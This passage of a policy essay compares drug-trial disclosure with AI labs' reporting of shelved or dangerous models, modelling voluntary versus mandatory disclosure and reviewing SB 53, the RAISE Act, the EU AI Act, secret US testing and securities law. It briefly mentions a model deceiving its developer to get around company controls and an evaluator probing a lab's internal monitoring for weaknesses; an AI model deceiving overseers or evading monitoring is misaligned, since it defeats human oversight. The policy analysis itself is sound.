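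Some sponsors avoid the event that triggers their legal duty to report results. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites research showing that some left finished trials marked as "ongoing" so that the results never became due. Google's "experimental" label for Gemini 2.5 Pro similarly delayed when the company said it owed the public a model card.

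Posted results don't always match published ones either. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) compared late-stage trials in leading journals with their registry entries and found at least one discrepancy in 74% of the trials. Many of these discrepancies may be harmless, but readers can look into them only because they have two versions to compare.

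### Choosing the outcome in advance

Registration also stops researchers from choosing their main outcome after they have seen the data. Suppose a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial on any one measure. If researchers try 20 independent measures, the chance that at least one looks good is

1 − 0.975^20 ≈ 40%.

They could then report that measure as if it had been the purpose of the trial. An AI lab does something similar when it chooses its best benchmarks to report, but a patient may take a drug for years because of the reported result.

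*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%). Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance but none of the earlier ones.

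Their best evidence that registration mattered is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. Without registration, researchers might have presented many of these trials as successes, and the later trials would have looked much like the earlier ones.

Kaplan and Irvin also tested other explanations. About 60% of trials in both periods compared the drug with a placebo, so drugs in the later trials did not face tougher competition. Unpublished failures probably don't explain the change either, because researchers publish nearly all trials of this size.

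Even so, they say that their study can't prove that registration caused the fall. The registered trials were all more recent than the unregistered ones, so anything else that changed around 2000 could be responsible. Ordinary heart care had improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to add much. The government had also become more closely involved in designing the trials. Registration might account for only part of the fall of 49 percentage points.

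### Where the comparison breaks down

Turner could work out what was missing from the journals because the FDA had a nearly complete list of the relevant trials. No regulator has a comparable list of the tests AI labs have run, so outsiders can't calculate what share of their bad results the labs publish. It could be higher or lower than the 4 in 37 for older antidepressants.

A drug company also sets a trial's main outcome before treating the first patient. AI labs choose their own tests and often change them, sometimes for good reasons. A benchmark stops being useful once every model does well on it, and a tester may discover a dangerous behaviour that nobody had thought to look for. Registering a test plan could help outsiders spot missing results, but a lab that stuck rigidly to its plan might miss the most important problem.

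Medicine's deadlines for publishing trial results are also too long for AI. A drug remains the same chemical for decades, so results that arrive a year late are still useful to doctors and patients. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. If it had taken a year to publish the shelved model's test results, they would have had little practical use by then.

Unlike AI labs, drug companies have no reason to play up the dangers of their products, because toxicity doesn't make a drug more impressive. Evidence from medicine can therefore show how companies hide danger, but not how often they exaggerate it. It applies better to misalignment than to dangerous capabilities, because misalignment, like a side effect, doesn't make a product look better.

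Finally, shelving a drug protects people more completely than shelving a model, because patients stop taking the drug once the trials end, while a lab's staff may go on using the model.

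## What mandatory disclosure rules would change

Drug companies have to report their trial results to the FDA, and lawmakers have begun to impose similar but weaker duties on AI labs. These duties can backfire, because a lab that has to disclose whatever it finds may decide not to investigate.

### Why labs might stop testing

Suppose a lab can pay 10 for a test that shows for certain whether its new model is dangerous, and everyone thinks there is a 20% chance that it is. Outsiders value a safe model at 100 and a dangerous one at 0.

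If the law makes the lab publish any result it has, outsiders who see no result conclude that the lab didn't test, and they value the model at 80. If the lab tests, there is an 80% chance that they value the model at 100 and a 20% chance that they value it at 0. The average is still 80, but the lab has to pay for the test, so it doesn't test.

Testing looks better if the lab may keep a bad result to itself. As long as outsiders value a silent lab at 80, a lab that tests can expect

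0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 80 − 10 = 86.

Every lab therefore tests. Outsiders realise that only labs with dangerous models now stay silent, so the value of silence falls to zero. Labs end up with 70 on average, less than the 80 they had under compulsory disclosure, but outsiders learn which models are dangerous.

Matthews and Postlewaite published the general version of this result in 1985. As *How to Sell Hard Information* (2020) summarises it, sellers take a fully revealing test and disclose the result when disclosure is voluntary, but don't take the test when disclosure is mandatory. Outsiders' expectations can also force a seller to test. If the test cost 50, the lab in the example would rather skip it, but once outsiders assumed that it had tested, it would get nothing if it stayed silent, so it would have to pay for the test.

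Testing costs some labs less than others, and outsiders can't tell which labs those are. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) includes this in its model. Suppose that 20 of 100 labs have dangerous models, split evenly between 50 labs that can run the test for 10 and 50 that lack the staff and would have to spend 90. Under voluntary disclosure, the first 50 test, and 40 of them publish a clean result while 10 hide a bad one. Of the 60 silent labs, 20 have dangerous models, including 10 that don't know it, so a silent lab's model has a 33% chance of being dangerous. Under mandatory disclosure, no lab tests and the chance stays at 20%.

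Either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better for society. Under voluntary disclosure, labs prove 40 models safe, but 10 labs knowingly sell dangerous ones, and outsiders think too badly of the labs that never tested. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition that determines which effect is larger.

So far, a bad result has only reduced the lab's sales. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) distinguishes this kind of information from information that someone can use to make the product more valuable. If the lab could make a dangerous model safe for 20, the test would be worth 0.2 × 80 = 16, and the lab would pay 10 for it even if it had to publish the result. In Shavell's model, sellers who must disclose investigate when it is worthwhile, while those who may stay silent investigate too much.

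That argument is less reassuring for AI, because people who didn't buy the model bear much of the harm. Suppose customers would still pay 70 for a model that was dangerous mainly to other people. Making it safe would then cost 20 and raise its price by only 30. The test would be worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 to the lab, so the lab wouldn't run it.

Strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful, would restore the missing cost. Polinsky and Shavell find that disclosure rules then make no difference, because customers who expect full compensation don't need to know the risk. But no lab could pay for a large enough catastrophe. Friehe and Schulte (2017), who study liability alongside regulatory approval, find that a firm may learn too little about its product's risks when it isn't liable for all the harm.

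Labs also usually have some idea of what a test will show. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) gives the example of a homeowner who suspects there is water under the foundations and can hire a surveyor to check. Suppose a safe model is worth 100, a dangerous one is worth nothing, and a test costs 10. Half of all labs think their model is 10% likely to be dangerous, and the other half think 50%. Labs must publish any result but can't fix the model. A confident lab expects 90 − 10 = 80 from testing, so it tests. A worried lab expects only 50 − 10 = 40, so it skips the test and is valued at 50, like the other worried labs. A missing result now means a 50% chance of danger, compared with 30% across all labs, even though no lab has broken the law or hidden anything.

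### Reporting at release or at internal use

Whether a disclosure rule helps outsiders tell danger from weakness depends on which event triggers the duty to report. In the earlier example, 27 of 100 expected models did not appear. Of those, 12 were weak, eight were dangerous and seven were fine, so a missing model had a 30% chance of being dangerous and a 44% chance of being weak.

A duty to report at release fills gaps in what labs publish about models on sale, but it doesn't explain any of the 27 missing models, because it doesn't apply to models that are never released. It could even increase their number. If the prospect of a public report led labs to hold back all ten dangerous models instead of eight, 29 would be missing, and the probability that a missing model is dangerous would be 34%.

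Disclosure rules triggered by release also give a lab a reason to keep a model internal. Suppose releasing a model is worth 100 to a lab and using it only in the lab's own research is worth 90. If a required release report lowers the value of release by 15, through staff time, lost secrets and awkward questions, the lab will keep the model internal, and outsiders will get neither the report nor the chance to try the model. The report changes the lab's decision only when the two options are already close in value, which they may be for a lab whose best model does much of its research. This incentive is also a reason to worry about the internal-only option that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating in November.

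Tying a report to a launch also makes the people writing it rush, because few managers will delay an important product to improve its report. A fixed schedule, such as a quarterly report on all the models a lab uses, would avoid this, but until the next report, readers would have to rely on evidence about older models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra within eleven weeks, so a quarterly report might have missed the whole episode.

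If labs had to report when they began using a model internally, silence about a model would suggest that it was weak, because a lab has little use for a model worse than the one its staff already have. Suppose labs used all the dangerous and fine models internally, but only four of the twelve weak ones. They would then report 19 of the 27 missing models, and the remaining eight would all be weak.

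The result depends on how the rule defines use. A lab could say that staff were still "testing" a model that was writing much of the lab's code. If labs avoided the duty this way for three of the eight dangerous models, three of the eleven unexplained models would be dangerous, or 27%, almost as high as with no rule. A definition based on what a model has access to, or how many staff use it, would be harder to avoid than one based on the lab's purpose.

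### Set tests and stated reasons

A regulator could remove labs' temptation to avoid testing by ordering every lab to run certain tests. Polinsky and Shavell agree that a government able to control testing perfectly should also require disclosure, but they give examples of how incomplete testing rules are in practice. American bicycle makers have to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers have to test how their products resist a flame but not whether the smoke is toxic.

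If labs also had to test unreleased models and publish the results, and the tests caught six of the eight dangerous ones, 21 models would have clean results. Two of those would be dangerous (10%) and 12 would be weak (57%). A clean result would reassure a regulator but worry an investor, particularly if it came from a hacking test that any strong model should do well on. Any danger the tests don't cover would stay hidden.

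Labs that design their own tests may choose uninformative ones. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, find that simple pass-or-fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose the test, and that a planner could improve the outcome by raising the standard for a pass. A regulator who wants to know how dangerous a model is would also need the score, since a model far below the threshold and one just under it would both pass.

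A disclosure duty that applies only above a danger threshold has a similar weakness. Franke and Simons (2023) model a rule that makes firms disclose if their value is below a set level. Low-value firms disclose because the rule requires it, high-value firms do so voluntarily, and those in the middle stay silent. With a danger threshold, the silent labs would be those whose models fall just short of it, and a regulator would probably want to know about those models.

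The most direct rule would require labs to say why they are withholding a model. Bar-Gill and Porat point out that if a seller must truthfully answer the question "Did you investigate and get bad news?", voluntary disclosure becomes mandatory. A lab could choose one or more reasons from a short list (safety, performance, cost or a government order). This would reveal little to rivals or attackers, and it is the only one of these rules that would require labs to say directly whether the reason is danger or weakness.

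The requirement to give a reason for withholding a model is also the hardest to enforce. A lab with a weak model would rather say the model was dangerous, and could usually find a bad safety test result to support the claim. If half of the twelve labs with weak models got away with this, 14 labs would cite danger, but only eight of them (57%) would have dangerous models. Requiring labs to keep the test results and internal messages behind their decisions would help, because an investigator could check them later. The rule also needs to specify when a lab must disclose. Otherwise a lab can say for a year that it is still working on the model and hasn't decided to withhold it.

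### Reports that only a regulator sees

The lab could instead give its evidence to a regulator in confidence. The regulator would no longer have to guess, but if it settled every case in private, the public would still put the chance of danger at 30%. If it publicly intervened in six of the eight dangerous cases, the public could lower its estimate to 2 in 21, or about 10%, when it saw no intervention.

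A lab that reports confidentially needn't worry about provoking rivals, which in Ding's model made advanced labs more willing to report. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that only governments see details of training and commercial plans. Evidence about dangers and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute their own reports, so that no company could benefit without taking part.

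Sharing evidence of dangerous capabilities with other developers would bring back part of the problem that Ding describes, because a rival could infer from the evidence that the lab was ahead. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that information about risks and information about progress overlap heavily. For a hacking model, the same test score can measure both. Governments could share the safeguards immediately and delay sharing the score, or withhold the lab's name, though the name is easy to guess when there are so few frontier labs.

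### The laws in December 2026

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their makers since August 2026. Companies can show that they comply with the European law by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which Meta declined to sign in 2025.

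| | Main triggers | Audience | Permitted redactions | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Release; every three months for internal use; 15 days after discovering a critical incident | The public for release reports; the state's Office of Emergency Services for the rest | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | $1 million per violation |
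| RAISE Act | Release; 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | The public; a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Similar to California's | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and Code | Two weeks after reaching a computing threshold; launch on the European market; serious incidents | The Commission's AI Office; the public gets summaries where needed | Almost none for the AI Office; sensitive details in public summaries | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

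SB 53's main duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. When they release a model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the role of any outside evaluators. If they redact something, they must describe what kind of information it was and why they removed it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. Readers can therefore usually tell that something was removed, and an investigator can later find out what it was.

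SB 53 counts a model as deployed when its developer makes it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to partners in April probably qualified, since the partners were using it to find flaws in their own software. But Anthropic had been using the model widely inside the company since February, and the law required no public report for those weeks.

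SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public can't learn anything from a missing one. The requirement also gives labs an incentive not to assess these risks, because a lab that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. SB 53 partly closes this gap by making each large developer publish a framework that explains how it assesses internal-use risks, and fining it if it doesn't follow the framework, but the developer still decides how demanding the framework is.

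SB 53 required no public report on GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, because OpenAI never released it. If staff used the model internally, the state may have received a summary. The law would also require an incident report if the model, outside a test, had deceived OpenAI to get around the company's controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The faults OpenAI described might not have met that standard. Outsiders learned of the decision not to release the model from a newspaper and a company statement, as they would have without the law.

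New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill, which would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. The main difference is that labs in New York will have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. The new office can also issue rules and will publish annual reports.

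Under the European law, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition for "systemic risk", or of knowing that it will. The law presumes the condition is met when training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. At least for models intended for the European market, the AI Office can therefore learn that a model exists before its launch, and can ask what happened if it isn't released. In Dye's model, this removes the regulator's doubt about whether the lab has a model, but not about whether the lab has tested it. The computing threshold takes no account of quality, so a notification is not evidence of either danger or weakness.

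Under the Code, a lab must send the fuller safety report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The lab can't redact the report unless national security laws require it, so it can't cite trade secrets to withhold parts of it from the regulator. Charnock and colleagues note that the Code also asks for qualified external evaluators to test models, and that Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with that law.

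Audits matter because a disclosure duty works only if somebody can find out what the lab knows. Suppose hiding a bad result is worth $50 million to a lab, and the chance of getting caught is 20%. A fine deters the lab only if it is above $250 million. At the same odds, California's $1 million maximum deters a single concealment only when the lab would gain less than $200,000 from it. Europe's maximum fine of 3% of annual sales would be $570 million for a lab selling at an annual rate of $19 billion, as Anthropic was early in 2026. Embarrassment may deter labs more than California's fines do, and SB 53 also protects employees who report certain dangers and violations, which raises the chance of getting caught. But American enforcement of clinical trial registration is a reason not to assume that regulators will collect the fines.

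Labs have offered some access voluntarily. Charnock and colleagues report that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to host embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's. In the first pilot, one METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues want such assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. An evaluator with that access could tell whether a lab had shelved a model but was still using it, which current laws don't require labs to reveal in any public report.

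### Secret tests and government orders

The US federal government has a voluntary scheme with no public results. An executive order in June 2026 called for a framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (Londoño, 2026) describes reports that the government would not publish the updated framework, its criteria, the companies it covers or the "trusted partners" who get early access. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

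Londoño, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, accepts that the government should keep details useful to attackers secret, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging it. If these stay secret, he argues, people will suspect that politics is as likely a reason for an approval as safety. The same applies to a delay. Outsiders don't know what a model passed if it comes out after the tests, or whether the government objected if it is late.

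The government has shown that it can stop a release. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw them. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited its initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls this arrangement a licensing system in practice, although the June executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

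Outsiders knew about the June order because two models disappeared from the market. An order or request before launch could stay secret, and that possibility changes what outsiders should infer from any missing model. Suppose officials can tell that a model is powerful but not whether it is safe, so they quietly stop half of the strong models that Lab B, which usually led its rivals, would otherwise have released.

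| Lab B's withheld models | Weak | Strong and safe | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab decides alone | 18% | 9% | 73% |
| Officials also stop half of its other strong models | 13% | 34% | 53% |

A withheld model is now even less likely to be weak, so investors and rivals should be more impressed. But it is also less likely to be dangerous, because the decision to withhold it no longer depends only on the lab's test results. If officials could identify dangerous models perfectly and stopped only those, the probability of danger would be about 75%, so how strongly a government order signals danger depends on how well the government tests.

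A lab with a weak model could also hint that officials had asked it to delay release. Outsiders couldn't check, because the list of companies in the framework is secret. A public register listing only the date of each order and the model it covers would remove this excuse without revealing test results. Officials might object that even this would tell foreign governments which models to steal, but they could publish each entry after the order expired.

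Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major congressional proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies. None of the three had become law by 4 December.

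### What a company must tell investors

A lab that sells shares to the public also has to file an S-1, a registration document describing its business and risks, with the SEC. Investors can sue if the document misstates a material fact or omits one that the rules required, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them.

Securities law covers weakness better than danger. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, and a flagship model that has fallen badly behind its rivals would often qualify. A danger to the public is material only to the extent that it could cost the company money through lawsuits, bans or lost customers. SB 53's risk assessments, by contrast, cover catastrophic risks, and the law doesn't require labs to disclose disappointing benchmark scores. A lab subject to both laws has some duty to disclose each kind of bad news,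 though to different audiences and at different times.

The duty to disclose is strongest when a company sells shares. A listed company has to file regular reports and disclose certain events, but it has no general duty to announce every important fact as soon as it learns it. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled that pure silence doesn't violate the main anti-fraud rule, although a misleading half-truth does. Meta could therefore say nothing about Avocado's delay without breaking that rule, but would have taken a legal risk by claiming the model was on schedule.

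Anthropic's filings show how this duty can reveal information about danger. The company filed its S-1 publicly on 26 October 2026. In an amendment on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects a large enough speed-up in its research. Anthropic said it was relying on expectations about future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

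The amendment disclosed more than the public version of Anthropic's August risk report, and came five days after METR published its own estimate of the speed-up. METR's report may have prompted the disclosure as much as securities law did. Once METR's finding was public, an S-1 that left out the threshold would have been awkward to defend if the company later admitted crossing it.

The disclosure was a warning, but it was also good news for shareholders, since faster research should produce better products. That makes it easier to admit than a weak model. Companies also list many possible risks in their S-1s to protect themselves from lawsuits, so readers learn almost nothing from a general statement that AI could be dangerous. The amendment is more informative because the company says in it that it has crossed a particular threshold.

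Fear of lawsuits can turn a company's silence from a bad sign into a good one. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, model a company that investors can sue for failing to disclose bad news. The risk of a lawsuit makes the company more willing to disclose bad news, so investors think better of it when it says nothing. It then has less reason to pay to announce good news. Once a lab is publicly listed, a quarter without news might therefore mean that its next model is going well. Silence would be better evidence that the model isn't weak than that it isn't dangerous, because an investor is much less likely to sue over a danger that hasn't yet cost the company anything.

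Damages are an imperfect remedy because the company that pays them belongs partly to the investors who receive them. If investors who own 20% of a lab win $100 million from it, they lose $20 million of that through their own shares. *Liability for non-disclosure in IPOs* (Choi and Spier, 2026) accounts for this offset and finds that liability can deter harmful silence. But the best award may be zero if courts make too many mistakes or lawsuits cost too much.

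Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, want securities law to make it harder for companies to raise vast sums while staying private, and to require listed companies to report major AI incidents promptly, including system failures and important changes to safeguards. They think company filings should cover commercial risks and leave out runaway superintelligence. Under their rules, outsiders would learn more about weak products and failures that had already cost money, but little about a danger that a lab had found in testing and that hadn't yet harmed anyone.

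### What disclosure rules cost

Labs can reasonably object when a disclosure rule makes them help their rivals. A report on the pace of a lab's research may reveal which methods sped it up, and a shelved model's results can show competitors which approach to avoid.

California's redaction rules let labs remove trade secrets and details that would help attackers. They also allow redactions for "public safety", which can cover a great deal, and the lab makes the first decision about what to remove. The worst results are the easiest to describe as too dangerous to publish. Regulators could read a sample of the redacted passages every year and publish how many of the redactions they thought were justified.

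Rules can also turn testing into a formality. Once a law lists certain tests, a lab has a reason to train its models to pass them, and its staff spend time on known problems instead of looking for new ones. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, ask whether firms or regulators should investigate product harms, and point out that firms can start early but must divert resources from innovation. In an AI lab, the people best able to test a model are often needed to make the next one safer. A regulator could update the tests every few months and keep some secret until the lab had to run them.

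The burden is heaviest for small companies because much of the cost is fixed. If a full report costs $2 million, that is 0.4% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 10% for one with $20 million. This explains why California and New York reserve their fullest duties for large developers. But a small company can also train a dangerous model, or weaken the safeguards on one someone else has released. Exempting small companies saves them money but doesn't make their silence any more reassuring. Lawmakers could ask them for a one-page notice of any serious danger they find, and pay for an outside test when a notice warrants one.
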